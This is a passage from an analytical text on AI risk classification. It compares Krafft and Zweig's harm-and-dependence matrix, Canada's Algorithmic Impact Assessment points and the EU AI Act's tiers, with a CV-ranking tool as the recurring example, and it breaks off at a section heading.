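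The five versions of the axis compare as follows:

| Factor | Krafft and Zweig | AI Ethics Impact Group | Krafft and colleagues | Network AI | Heesen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another system or provider to turn to | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human check before the decision takes effect | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Challenge or correction afterwards | Yes | Yes | Not separately | Yes | Yes |
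| People can judge the output or make an informed choice | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Unpredictability of the system | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Only the ability to go elsewhere appears in all five.

### Overriding is not the same as challenging

Some of the literature on AI ethics treats an official's power to override a system and a person's power to challenge it as the same thing. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) says that the people affected should be able to question outcomes and correct errors, then suggests that developers could implement contestability by letting users override the system's recommendations. That works only if the user is also the person affected, which is not the case when a recruiter uses a system to assess job applicants.

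Writers on human control often focus on the operator. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) requires, among other things, that operators understand the situation, have a usable interface and have the authority to make final decisions. An office could meet these three requirements and still discard every complaint it receives.

Researchers on contestability usually start from the relationship between the people subject to decisions and those who control the system. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) cites Sarra's argument that a "human in the loop", a person who takes part in the decision, is insufficient without a "dialectical exchange" between the two groups. It also quotes Alfrink and co-authors' definition, which requires contestable AI to establish "a procedural relationship between decision subjects and human controllers".

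*Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (2024) describes one form such an exchange could take. The system gives its decision to the person concerned, she asks the human controller to modify it, and the controller can change it based on her feedback. This requires a channel for her request and somebody with the power to act on it. If there is no channel, the controller corrects only the mistakes they happen to notice. An organisation that gives nobody this power can receive complaints but can't change the decision in response.

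Neither power can fully replace the other, because officials and the people they decide about know different things. An official usually checks the output against the file. If the file wrongly records that a claimant has a second job, even a careful check will confirm the wrong decision, and only the claimant can say that the job doesn't exist. But she sees only her own case, so she can't tell that the software rejects people from her district twice as often as others. An official who handles hundreds of cases might notice that pattern.

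People also disagree about when contesting should happen. Lyons, Velloso and Miller, in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), analysed responses to a discussion paper on Australia's AI ethics framework. Most respondents saw contesting as a step after a decision, such as an appeal, rather than something to design into a system. Respondents also called for notice of the decision, an explanation that gives people grounds to contest it, and an accessible process. Alfrink and co-authors want systems to be open to human intervention throughout their life.

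An employer that takes contestability seriously needs both individual appeals and consultation on the design of its hiring tools. If a CV tool marks down everyone with a career gap, 30 successful appeals would help 30 people but leave the rule in place for the next applicant. Consultation on the design could address the rule, but it won't help someone the tool has already rejected.

A single score for this axis can hide the difference between overriding a decision and challenging it. Suppose an assessor rates switchability, oversight and redress from 0 to 2, where 2 means the greatest dependence, and adds up the ratings. A fully automated tax assessment with a thorough human objection procedure gets 2 for switchability, 2 for oversight and 0 for redress. A benefits office where officials carefully check every output, but claimants have no appeal, gets 2, 0 and 2. Both score 4, but the tax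 office needs someone to check its assessments before they go out, while the benefits office needs an appeals procedure.

Using the worst rating instead of the sum wouldn't solve this. Both systems would get a 2, as would most of what the state does, because people can rarely choose another authority. Publishing the separate ratings next to the combined one is better because they show what to fix, though setting the tier may still require a single position on the axis.

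### The CV tool on the second axis

An applicant can avoid the CV tool by applying elsewhere, but even a city with many employers offers much less choice if those employers bought the same tool. Few applicants could find out in advance which software an employer uses.

She can't judge the output either, because the rejection doesn't include her score, her rank or anyone else's CV. She can't tell whether the tool made a mistake or other candidates were stronger. If the tool learned from the employer's past hiring decisions, the employer may not know exactly what raises a candidate's score.

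The recruiters are allowed to invite the applicant in 200th place, but if they never read that far down the list, the tool is making the final decision for most applicants. An accurate assessment would therefore rate oversight as high for the top of the list and close to zero for the rest, whereas one based only on the recruiters' formal powers would give the employer a good rating.

Redress is the weakest part, because an applicant has nobody to send an objection to unless the employer has set up a procedure, whatever legal rights she may have. The employer could recalculate her score in a second, but that won't get her the job if it has already hired someone else.

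The overall result would probably be somewhere in the middle of the axis, since her ability to apply elsewhere and the recruiters' formal freedom offset the missing appeal. This middling rating would conceal that an applicant near the bottom of the list has no protection at this employer. The employer could change that fairly cheaply by telling applicants that it uses a ranking tool, letting them request a human reading before it fills the post, and having a recruiter do that reading without seeing the original score. If too many people asked, the recruiters would again have the pile of CVs that led the employer to buy the tool, so the employer might have to limit requests to applicants who can point to something specific that the tool could have misread. To do that, applicants would need to know roughly what the tool looks for.

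## Combining harm and dependence into five classes

An assessor rates a system's potential harm and people's dependence on its decisions separately, but the operator needs a single list of duties. To combine the two ratings, Krafft and Zweig draw the scales as the sides of a square. Harm increases from left to right and dependence from top to bottom. Harmless systems that people can easily avoid are at the top left, in green, and dangerous ones that nobody can escape are at the bottom right, in red. The square contains five classes, numbered 0 to 4.

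The duties are cumulative, so an operator in class 3 also has the duties of classes 1 and 2. The duties in the table come from the 2019 report. The examples, and the kind of control behind each class, come from the later article by Krafft and colleagues.

| Class | Kind of control | Main duties | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Market choice | None in advance; supervisors investigate if they suspect harm | Clothes that software picks and a shop sends by post |
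| 1 | Outcome checks | Name the quality measure and learning method, explain the system's role in the decision, let outsiders test it | Advertising on a search engine |
| 2 | Tests of objectives | Disclose the kinds of data used, let supervisors recalculate the quality figures | Recruitment |
| 3 | Process audits | Open the training data, the learning procedure and individual decisions to inspection | Cancer diagnosis |
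| 4 | No use | Do without the system | Contested: autonomous weapons, targeted political advertising |

### What the classes require

In the class 0 example, a customer receives a batch of clothes, keeps what she likes and returns the rest at little or no cost. A shop that keeps sending the wrong clothes usually loses customers to competitors, so supervisors step in only if they have grounds for suspicion, such as software that seems to advertise more expensive items to one group of people. They would then compare average prices, check whether the difference could be due to chance, and perhaps move the system up a class. The AI Ethics Impact Group expects most AI systems to belong in class 0.

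Some systems will turn out to be more harmful than they first looked. Krafft and Zweig cite a survey in which 35% of Ryanair passengers who wouldn't pay extra sat apart from their travelling companions, compared with an average of 18%. This looked like an annoyance until the Royal Aeronautical Society studied evacuations and found that separated families move towards each other, sometimes against the escape routes, and can slow everyone down. Krafft and Zweig concluded that seat allocation software needs permanent monitoring.

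Class 1 is for small harms that add up. A single biased advertisement barely harms a search engine's user, but a search engine that consistently favours its owner's products distorts competition. Outsiders can detect this without seeing the code if they can feed in searches and compare the results. In 2017 more than 4,000 people donated their Google results for a set of searches, and researchers found hardly any personalisation. Krafft and Zweig therefore put Google's search engine in class 1, at least for the danger of one-sided information. They put Facebook's news feed in class 2 because outsiders could hardly run the same test on it. When information is missing, they assume the worst case, which gives operators a reason to be open.

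In class 2, supervisors check the system's objective. They can't do this with a human decision-maker, whose real motives stay hidden. If developers prepare the software for such checks, a supervisor can verify that it meets a particular fairness requirement without understanding everything else it does. The operator must also disclose which characteristics the system uses, so that supervisors can look for sex or age and for data that reveal them indirectly. For example, a person's purchases at a chemist's often reveal their sex.

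Audits in Class 3 resemble the testing of aircraft autopilots. If software misses a tumour, the patient may die, and if it raises a false alarm, a healthy woman may lose a breast. Auditors therefore get the training data and settings, which let them repeat the learning process, and they must be able to trace individual decisions. Publishing the code alone wouldn't be enough. In 2017 France released its tax calculation software, which had about 17,000 variables and 1,000 functions and was written in an in-house programming language. The release didn't include the program needed to run that language, so researchers couldn't test the software until participants in a hackathon wrote one.

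The 2019 report would also limit class 3 operators to methods that humans can follow, such as linear regression or a single decision tree. That would rule out neural networks, the usual technique for reading scans. If a neural network finds more cancers than a decision tree, the rule would make mistakes more common, though easier to explain. The later article says only that such a restriction may be necessary.

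Class 4 is the least settled. Krafft and colleagues would hardly accept a system that could do severe enough harm if it is too complex to predict and works efficiently only without human involvement. They mention weapons that kill without oversight, and note the controversy over whether to ban targeted political advertising. The 2019 report had put election advertising in class 3. It also allowed an exception in class 4 for systems with a provably large enough overall benefit, whereas the AI Ethics Impact Group wanted regulators to prohibit everything in that class. The three publications disagree about where the ban begins even though they share an author.

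### Why the CV tool belongs in class 2

Krafft and colleagues put recruitment software in class 2 because its decisions have considerable but not existential consequences for people's welfare. The software may also learn to discriminate without applicants being able to see it. Outcome checks alone would be too weak for this combination, while the full audit that suits cancer diagnosis would be more than the harm justifies.

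A test of objectives still requires somebody to choose the objective, and definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and 20 of the women and 40 of the men are suitable. A tool that picks exactly those 60 people treats all suitable applicants alike but invites men twice as often. If it has to invite 30 people from each group, it must pass over ten suitable men and invite ten unsuitable women. The supervisor can verify that a tool follows either rule, but she can't use that check to decide which rule to require.

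A more serious limitation is that the class 2 duties are owed mainly to supervisors. They do not entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation or to a human reading of her CV. The scheme therefore sets how closely supervisors inspect a system by how hard its decisions are to contest, but it does not make those decisions easier to contest. Inspection is a sensible response to bias that no applicant could detect alone, but it does little for someone whose CV the tool has misread.

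The class could also depend on what the employer tells applicants. The AI Ethics Impact Group extends class 3 to systems that operators use without the knowledge of the people affected. An employer that does not tell applicants about its CV tool might therefore face a full audit, which it could avoid by adding a sentence to the job advertisement. This is a good incentive to be open, but avoiding a full audit is a large reward for so little disclosure.

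### One algorithm in five uses

The same recommendation algorithm can appear almost anywhere in the matrix. It sorts a set of items, such as products or news reports, for each user based on past behaviour. Krafft and Zweig describe several uses for it, and the AI Ethics Impact Group plots five.

| What the algorithm selects | Class | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing advertisements | 0 | An unsuitable suggestion |
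| Search results | 1 | One-sided information, if personalisation increases |
| Job advertisements | 2 | Older people never see certain jobs |
| Election advertisements | 3 | Some parties reach fewer voters |
| Access to medicines or therapies | Not specified | A patient misses a treatment or gets the wrong one |

The operator may have to change the training data and meet different quality standards, but the code can be identical. In the election case, the harm goes well beyond the people who see the advertisements. German broadcasting law gives parties equal access to advertising slots on radio and television, and Krafft and Zweig think the principle should also apply to the internet. Software that neglected some parties, even by accident, would undermine equal access.

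They don't assign a class to the medical use, but they suggest that society might choose not to use learning systems at all for advertising medical services, which would amount to class 4.

So nobody can certify the code once and for all. Krafft and Zweig reject the idea of an "Algorithmen-TÜV", a technical inspection for algorithms like the one German cars have to pass, because it would examine the software apart from its use. Without a one-time certificate, supervision is harder. If an online shop adds medicines to its range, its recommendation system may need a new class even though the code hasn't changed. The software supplier may never find out, so the shop has to have the duty to reclassify the system.

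### Turning two ratings into one class

Krafft and colleagues' general rule is that risk rises with potential harm and with the scope for agency loss, but they give no formula for combining the two scales. The rule isn't enough to rank two systems when each is higher on a different scale, as with the benefit payments.

Invented scores between 0 and 1 illustrate the difficulty. A hospital's diagnostic software gets 0.9 for harm but only 0.2 for dependence, because doctors examine every scan themselves. The CV tool gets 0.5 for both.

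| System | Harm | Dependence | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic software | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.18 |
| CV tool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

An assessor who adds the scores ranks the diagnostic software above the CV tool, in line with the examples for classes 2 and 3, but multiplying the scores reverses the order.

Multiplying harm by dependence would make sense if dependence were the share of mistakes that nobody catches, since the product would then be the harm from those mistakes. But a dependence score of 0.2 is only a position on a rough scale that combines several things. Multiplication also gives any system with a dependence score of 0 a risk of zero, however many people it could kill. Addition avoids this, but it treats a given reduction in dependence as equally valuable whether the possible harm is a death or an ugly jacket.

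The choice between adding and multiplying affects duties as well as rankings. Dividing the range of possible sums into five equal bands puts both the CV tool and the diagnostic software in class 2. With five equal bands for the product, the CV tool falls into class 1 and the diagnostic software into class 0, where it would have no special duties. If systems were spread evenly across the square, adding would put 8% of them in class 0 and multiplying would put 52% there. A legislator could choose different bands, but would then be deciding directly which class systems fall into, which the formula was supposed to determine.

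Small differences in scoring matter too. If another assessor gives the diagnostic software 0.75 for harm, she still considers it much more dangerous than the CV tool, but the sum falls to 0.95 and the software ranks below the CV tool on that measure as well.

Using only the higher of the two scores wouldn't solve the problem. It would rank the diagnostic software above the CV tool, but it would also put a city's only bus timetable app in a high class because passengers have no alternative.

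In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that typical grids of this kind can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly under 10%. They can also give a smaller risk the higher rating. For example, a grid might split both scales at 0.5 and rate a system as high-risk only if it exceeds 0.5 on both. A system scoring 0.51 on both would be high-risk, while one scoring 0.9 for harm and 0.45 for dependence wouldn't, although its scores have a larger sum and a larger product.

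Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when severe hazards tend to be rare and mild ones common. The German matrix could have a similar problem if the most dangerous systems also have the most safeguards, as in medicine. Cox's results don't carry over completely, because he compared each matrix with a true risk calculated from frequency and severity, and dependence isn't a frequency. This difference makes it harder to prove that the German matrix has errors, but it doesn't make errors less likely.

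Krafft and colleagues call the relationship between the scales and the level of regulation heuristic, and consider rigid boundaries between categories "hardly appropriate" because risk tolerance depends on social values. Regulators would still have to examine each case in detail. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the matrix ranks systems badly, but it doesn't help an employer that needs to know whether to disclose its data, because a legal duty to disclose either applies or doesn't.

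Evidence for having exactly five classes is also thin. Krafft and Zweig report that the division had held up in their discussions with experts, but their most urgent recommendation was to test the matrix in workshops where consumer advocates, companies, politicians and lawyers would jointly classify real systems. They expected disagreement, which a workshop can settle only among the people who attend. For example, they thought the Chinese government would see much less harm in its planned citizen score than they did, because it would think the benefits to society outweighed the damage.

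### When an appeal lowers the class

A good appeals procedure lowers dependence, so it can also lower a system's class. In the income tax example, the right to object partly makes up for the tax office's monopoly.

This becomes circular if the law makes an appeals procedure one of the duties of a higher class. Imagine that employers in class 2 have to offer appeals and those in class 1 don't:

1. An employer without appeals is in class 2, so it has to introduce them.
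2. Applicants now depend less on the CV tool's decision, and the tool drops to class 1.
3. Class 1 carries no duty to offer appeals, so the employer abolishes them.
4. Dependence rises again, and the tool is back in class 2.

The German classes don't contain exactly this loop, because their duties concern disclosure and inspection, but they have a related problem. An employer that introduces appeals might drop to class 1 and avoid the test of objectives. Appeals are a poor substitute for that test, because they are unlikely to expose a bias that no individual applicant can see.

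The best reply is to classify systems by their risk before safeguards. At least at the top of the scale, the AI Ethics Impact Group instead lets developers adjust a class 4 system until its harm or dependence is low enough for class 3. This gives developers a reason to build safer systems, but supervisors would have to make sure the adjustment lasts.

"Before safeguards" is harder to define than it sounds. Even the clothing example depends on cheap returns, which are a safeguard. Without them, a customer would lose the price of a coat after a wrong guess.

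A workable test is whether the operator could withdraw the protection on its own. A taxpayer's legal right to object would count towards a lower class, but an email address that an employer has voluntarily set up for complaints wouldn't. Competition between employers would also count, because no single employer controls it. The legal right would have to apply regardless of class, or the classification would again be circular.

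Under this test, an employer with an excellent voluntary appeals procedure would have the same duties as one with none, which weakens the incentive to offer such a procedure. Supervisors could instead reward the better employer by, for instance, inspecting it less often. That seems preferable to removing it from the class, because supervisors could return to the usual inspection schedule if the procedure disappeared.

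### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government uses points instead of a matrix and gives limited credit for safeguards. Its departments have to complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire about each automated decision system they plan to use. In the version of May 2026, 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points and 41 questions about mitigation carry up to 77. The share of the maximum risk score determines the impact level:

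| Level | Impact | Share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate | 26–50% |
| III | High | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high | 76–100% |

A department can deduct 15% from its risk score only if it gets at least 80% of the mitigation points. A project with 90 risk points would have 53% of the maximum and be at level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and it would be at level II, but with 61 it would stay at level III. The deduction cannot lower a project by more than one level, and a project with the maximum risk score would still be at level IV.

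This cap limits the circularity problem, and two other rules reduce it further. The measures a department has to take because of its level don't change that level unless the department completes a new assessment with updated information. Departments also have to tell people about any available ways to challenge a decision, whatever the level, so they can't escape that duty by improving their score.

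The questionnaire separates factors that the German matrix combines. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), questions about whether a decision's effects are reversible and whether the system decides alone count as risk, while a process for challenging decisions counts as mitigation. The average mitigation question is worth less than two points, so a department could probably get the deduction without such a process.

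The treatment of human involvement may still be circular. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version that took effect in April 2023, allowed fully automated decisions at levels I and II but required a human to make the final decision at levels III and IV. If full automation adds points, a department whose system falls just inside level III could bring in a human, redo the assessment and drop to level II, where the human would no longer be required.

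Because the points are added together, moderate scores in many areas can outweigh a severe risk in one. Questions about data are worth up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for questions about impact. A hypothetical project with the maximum score for impact and zero elsewhere would score 31% and fall in level II. Real projects would also score in other areas, but the example shows how poorly the level can reflect the severity of the harm.

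Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. For the risk questions, this is the opposite of Krafft and Zweig's worst-case rule and can put a poorly understood system at a lower level. For the mitigation questions, it is suitably cautious because departments get no credit for safeguards they can't confirm.

According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), outside experts check the answers only for projects at level II or above, and they begin by confirming the impact level. A department that wrongly puts itself at level I therefore avoids the review that would have caught the mistake. Departments must publish their assessments, so outsiders can at least look for such errors. For example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that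 helps manage the employment insurance workload, completed under an earlier version of the questionnaire, show 30 risk points, 29 mitigation points and no deduction. That score put the system at level I, which required neither peer review nor notice to clients.

### Separating the technology from its use

The matrix from the Weizenbaum Institute crosses risks from a system's use with risks from its design. In one of its examples, a dating app has so many parameters that people can't understand its results. The design risk is high, but the users chose the app and needn't fear physical or financial harm, so the app is in the green area.

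COMPAS, software that US judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is in the red area. A wrong estimate can affect someone's freedom, and defendants can't avoid the calculation. Researchers reported in 2016 that COMPAS overestimated the risk for people of colour. Another group found that using fewer than its 137 parameters could reduce the distortion and make the results easier to understand. The Weizenbaum authors think this change could move such software from red to yellow.

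Their matrix is more useful to developers than the German five-class scheme because one axis covers things developers can change. It is less useful for judging contestability because it puts the severity of the harm and the lack of any escape on the same axis, risk from use. If two employers use the same CV tool and only one offers appeals, the design risk is identical, and the difference has to appear on the axis that also reflects the value of the lost job. Simplifying COMPAS might give a defendant a fairer and clearer score, but she would still need a separate right to challenge it.

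## How the EU AI Act sorts systems into tiers

Under the AI Act, the developer checks whether its product fits any of a series of legal descriptions. Nobody has to score the system, which is the first step in the German and Canadian schemes. The Act calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". For the CV tool, these are the software supplier and the employer.

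The Act covers only AI systems, and its legal definition requires software to infer from its input how to produce an output. Some automated decision-making systems therefore fall outside it, as the European Commission notes in its draft guidelines on high-risk classification. A tool that gives applicants one point per year of experience, under a rule written by a recruiter, would probably not count, even if it rejected many people. The German schemes would cover it because they start from the decision rather than the technique used to make it.

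| Tier | What puts a system there | Start of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | A practice described in Article 5 | 2 February 2025, or 2 December 2026 for later additions |
| High risk, by product | Article 6(1) and Annex I: safety-related AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| High risk, by use | Article 6(2) and Annex III: a use on a fixed list | 2 December 2027 |
| Transparency | Article 50: chatbots, synthetic content and a few others | 2 August 2026 |
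| Everything else | No match above | No duties specific to the tier |

### Banned practices

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet. Most of the bans are narrower than their names suggest. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording, under which social scoring is illegal only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A library that scored members on how promptly they return books could probably restrict borrowing by those with the worst scores, but a city couldn't use the same scores to refuse them housing.

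Some bans allow exceptions when there are human checks. The police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of their personality, but they may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child, and only with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. An appeals procedure would be a poor replacement for these checks, because they protect people who will never know that a camera scanned them.

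In 2026 legislators added bans on AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks these bans if it designs a system for that purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has no reasonable safeguards against them. An ordinary image generator can therefore leave the banned tier when its provider adds effective filters, much as the AI Ethics Impact Group would let developers adjust a class 4 system until it fits class 3. The provider also has to correct misuse that it observes or that people report.

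Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, notes that the high-risk annexes are easier to update than the bans. The Commission can change Annex III itself, subject to a veto by Parliament or the Council, whereas adding the two new bans took a full legislative procedure.

None of the bans covers the CV tool. Even the ban on inferring emotions at work applies only to inferences from biometric data such as facial images, and the tool reads text.

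### High risk because of the product

Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. The AI must be a product covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body before it goes on sale.

Software that finds tumours in scans will usually enter the tier this way, because EU law treats it as a medical device. The German matrix put cancer diagnosis in class 3 because a mistake could kill a patient. Under the Act, the tier depends on whether an older product law requires an outside assessment. This test is a reasonable proxy for physical danger, since lawmakers tend to require them for dangerous products, but it does not cover what a patient can do about a wrong result.

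*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed this route. Legislators thought the old definition of a safety component was unclear and risked catching harmless software. Under the new definition, software that stops a lift's doors closing on a passenger is a safety component, but software that decides where an empty lift should wait is not, because it serves only convenience. Convenience software still counts if its failure would endanger people. Products that need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meet the second condition.

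Legislators treated machinery differently. To avoid two overlapping sets of rules, they moved it to a part of Annex I where most of the Act doesn't apply directly, and told the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Whether factory workers get the same protection now depends on how well the Commission writes those requirements. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal on the whole amendment in late April 2026, but disagreements over Annex I's product list delayed it.

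### High risk because of the use

Annex III covers eight areas. The European Commission's draft guidelines go through the specific uses in each, of which these are examples:

| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, emotion recognition |
| Critical infrastructure | Road traffic, supply of water and electricity |
| Education and training | Admissions, evaluation of learning outcomes |
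| Employment | Recruitment, management of workers |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Reliability of evidence, risk of reoffending |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Examination of asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assistance to judges, influence on elections |

A system isn't high-risk just because it operates in one of these areas. A program that draws up a school's timetable operates in education, but it matches none of the listed educational uses. Listed uses can also have exceptions. According to Springlex's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), remote identification excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller's face with her photograph.

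The list has gaps that are hard to explain by severity. A private landlord's tool for ranking tenants works almost exactly like the CV tool, and a wrong rejection could leave a family without a home, but it matches none of the uses under essential services. Credit scoring is on the list only when it evaluates natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. The Commission's draft also excludes the assessment of an owner who personally backs a loan to her company, because the company is the main beneficiary. She could still lose her livelihood if the bank's software wrongly rates her as unreliable.

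All the listed uses share one tier with the regulated products. A tool that ranks job applicants and one that helps decide asylum claims face the same basic requirements, though a rejected asylum seeker may have far more to lose. The requirements leave some room for adjustment, since providers have to manage the risks of their particular system. But the tier doesn't distinguish between serious and very serious harm, whereas the German matrix has three classes between the free market and a ban.

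### The CV tool under point 4(a)

Assume that the tool learned its scoring from past hiring decisions. Its supplier would classify it like this:

1. The tool infers a score from each CV, so it is an AI system.
2. It does nothing that Article 5 bans.
3. It is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one.
4. The supplier sells it for ranking applicants. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers AI systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, so the tool is high-risk.
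5. The exemption in Article 6(3) for systems that don't materially influence decisions is unavailable to systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their suitability is profiling.

The Commission's overview gives CV-sorting software as one of its examples of high risk, so this is an easy case.

Step 4 depends on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can't change that purpose by calling the product "document ranking software" and forbidding recruitment in the small print if its sales demonstration shows the product ranking CVs. The European Commission says in its draft that such a disclaimer fails when the provider's overall presentation promotes the excluded use.

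If a supplier built a tool for something else, such as sorting research papers, and an employer starts using it on CVs, the employer takes on a provider's duties because it has changed the tool's purpose. The same rule covers the online shop that starts selling medicines without telling its software supplier. A small employer could therefore acquire a software company's obligations without noticing.

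The employer's procedures don't affect the classification. If two employers use the same CV tool, both have a high-risk system, even if one rereads a CV on request and the other ignores every email. The European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because human involvement can't change what the system is for. The degree of involvement can serve only as evidence for the exemption, and a provider can't get the exemption just by requiring a human to take part.

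This avoids the circularity in the German matrix, because an appeals procedure can't lower a tool's tier. The drawback is that a tool stays in the same tier whether the employer's procedure is good or terrible.

### Transparency duties and the rest

Article 50 is mostly about telling people when they are dealing with AI. Providers must design chatbots so that people realise they are talking to a machine, and mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a form that software can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before the duties took effect (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). The July amendment gave providers of content generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output.

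Article 50 doesn't cover a CV tool that only reads documents, although deployers of listed high-risk systems have a separate duty to inform the people concerned. If the employer adds a chatbot that interviews applicants, Article 50 applies as well. Applicants need to know that the interviewer is a machine to contest its assessment, but this knowledge doesn't give them anyone to complain to.

Everything else is in the lowest tier, including the clothes recommendations in the German class 0 and probably most of the search advertising in class 1. The Act barely regulates this tier, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) labels "not regulated" in its diagram. All providers and deployers do have a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI. They used to have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge as best they could, but since the 2026 amendment they only have to take measures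 to support its development. Other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, apply whatever the tier.

### What the pyramid gets wrong

The Commission draws the Act as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. This is a useful first picture, but the same system can be on different levels depending on where it is used, and can carry the duties of two levels at once. For example, using AI to infer emotions from people's faces is banned at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it is on the high-risk list, and deployers also have a transparency duty towards the people being observed.

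The tiers don't rank systems by harm either. Software that watches office workers' faces to guess whether they are bored is in the top tier, which is banned. Software for robot-assisted surgery, which could kill someone, is one level down, in the high-risk tier. The two tiers make much more sense as a distinction between what a society refuses to accept and what it wants but considers dangerous than as a single scale of severity.

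General-purpose models don't fit the picture at all, since the Act regulates them by their capabilities and not by their use.

Novelli, Casolari, Rotolo and colleagues (2023) argued in *Taking AI Risks Seriously* that the AI Act's four risk categories depend on broad fields of application and stay fixed, so the law may misjudge how large a risk is. They would instead assess specific scenarios, looking at how the hazard, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability interact.

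### Where contestability enters

The Act's legislators did think about whether people can avoid, check or reverse a decision. They put these considerations in Article 7(2), which has 11 criteria for the Commission to take into account when it considers adding a use to Annex III. Five of them correspond to parts of the German axis of dependence:

| Component of dependence | Criterion | Official wording |
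|---|---|---|
| Human check | (d) | "the possibility for a human to override a decision" |
| Switchability | (g) | "not reasonably possible to opt-out from that outcome" |
| Unequal knowledge and market position | (h) | "an imbalance of power" |
| Correctability | (i) | "easily corrigible or reversible" |
| Redress | (k) | "effective measures of redress" |

The remaining criteria concern the system's purpose, how widely people use it, the data it uses, the harm it has already done, how intense and widespread further harm could be, and its benefits. The criteria therefore include both severity and dependence, but the legislators did not specify how to weight or combine them. The Commission has about as much freedom as a user of the Council of Europe's method.

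The Act's criteria closely match the German components on opting out. Criterion (g) includes the word "dependent" and covers practical as well as legal obstacles. An applicant who needs the job cannot in practice ignore an employer that uses the CV tool, even though she is legally free to.

Criterion (d) covers only overriding, so an official's power to reject the output counts in a system's favour even if claimants can't reach her.

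The imbalance of power in criterion (h) has no exact counterpart in the AI Ethics Impact Group's version of the axis. It is closer to Krafft and colleagues' agency loss, because the sources of imbalance that the Commission must consider include knowledge, along with status, authority, age, and economic or social circumstances.

A good appeals procedure will rarely count in a system's favour under criterion (i), which covers how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed. Under a proviso, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easy to correct or reverse. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it threatens those same interests, so in practice the criterion will almost always point towards high risk. This is too strict when an office wrongly refuses a benefit and pays it an hour later, but it is right when an applicant is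 turned down and the job goes to somebody else. It also prevents suppliers from arguing that a system is harmless just because its decisions can be undone.

Criterion (k) counts only redress provided by existing EU law, excluding claims for damages. An employer's voluntary complaints address therefore doesn't count, which is sensible because the employer could withdraw it. The restriction to EU law is harder to defend, because a taxpayer's right to object may work very well and still not count if it comes from national law.

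The Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, applies only to decisions based on listed high-risk systems. If the Commission cited that right as a reason to take a use off the list, people affected by that use would lose the right. A second condition for removals, that they must not lower the overall level of protection under EU law, should prevent this.

These criteria guide changes to the list and do not classify individual systems. A supplier can't use them to argue that its CV tool is harmless because its customers offer good appeals. Nor can a rejected tenant argue that her landlord's ranking tool is high-risk because she had nowhere else to go. She could at most try to persuade the Commission to add that use to the list, which would cover all such tools.

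The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as uses already listed. Tenant ranking might qualify, since housing is arguably an essential private service. Regulating a harmful use outside all eight areas as high-risk would require new legislation. Parliament or the Council can block any change the Commission makes within three months, or six if they extend the period.

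According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, this power applies only from 2 December 2027. The Commission has therefore had little opportunity to show how it would weigh, say, an imbalance of power against a large benefit. It received the power for five years from 1 August 2024, so 20 months of the first term will remain when the power starts to apply. The term renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must also review the list every year.

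### How legislators arrived at the list

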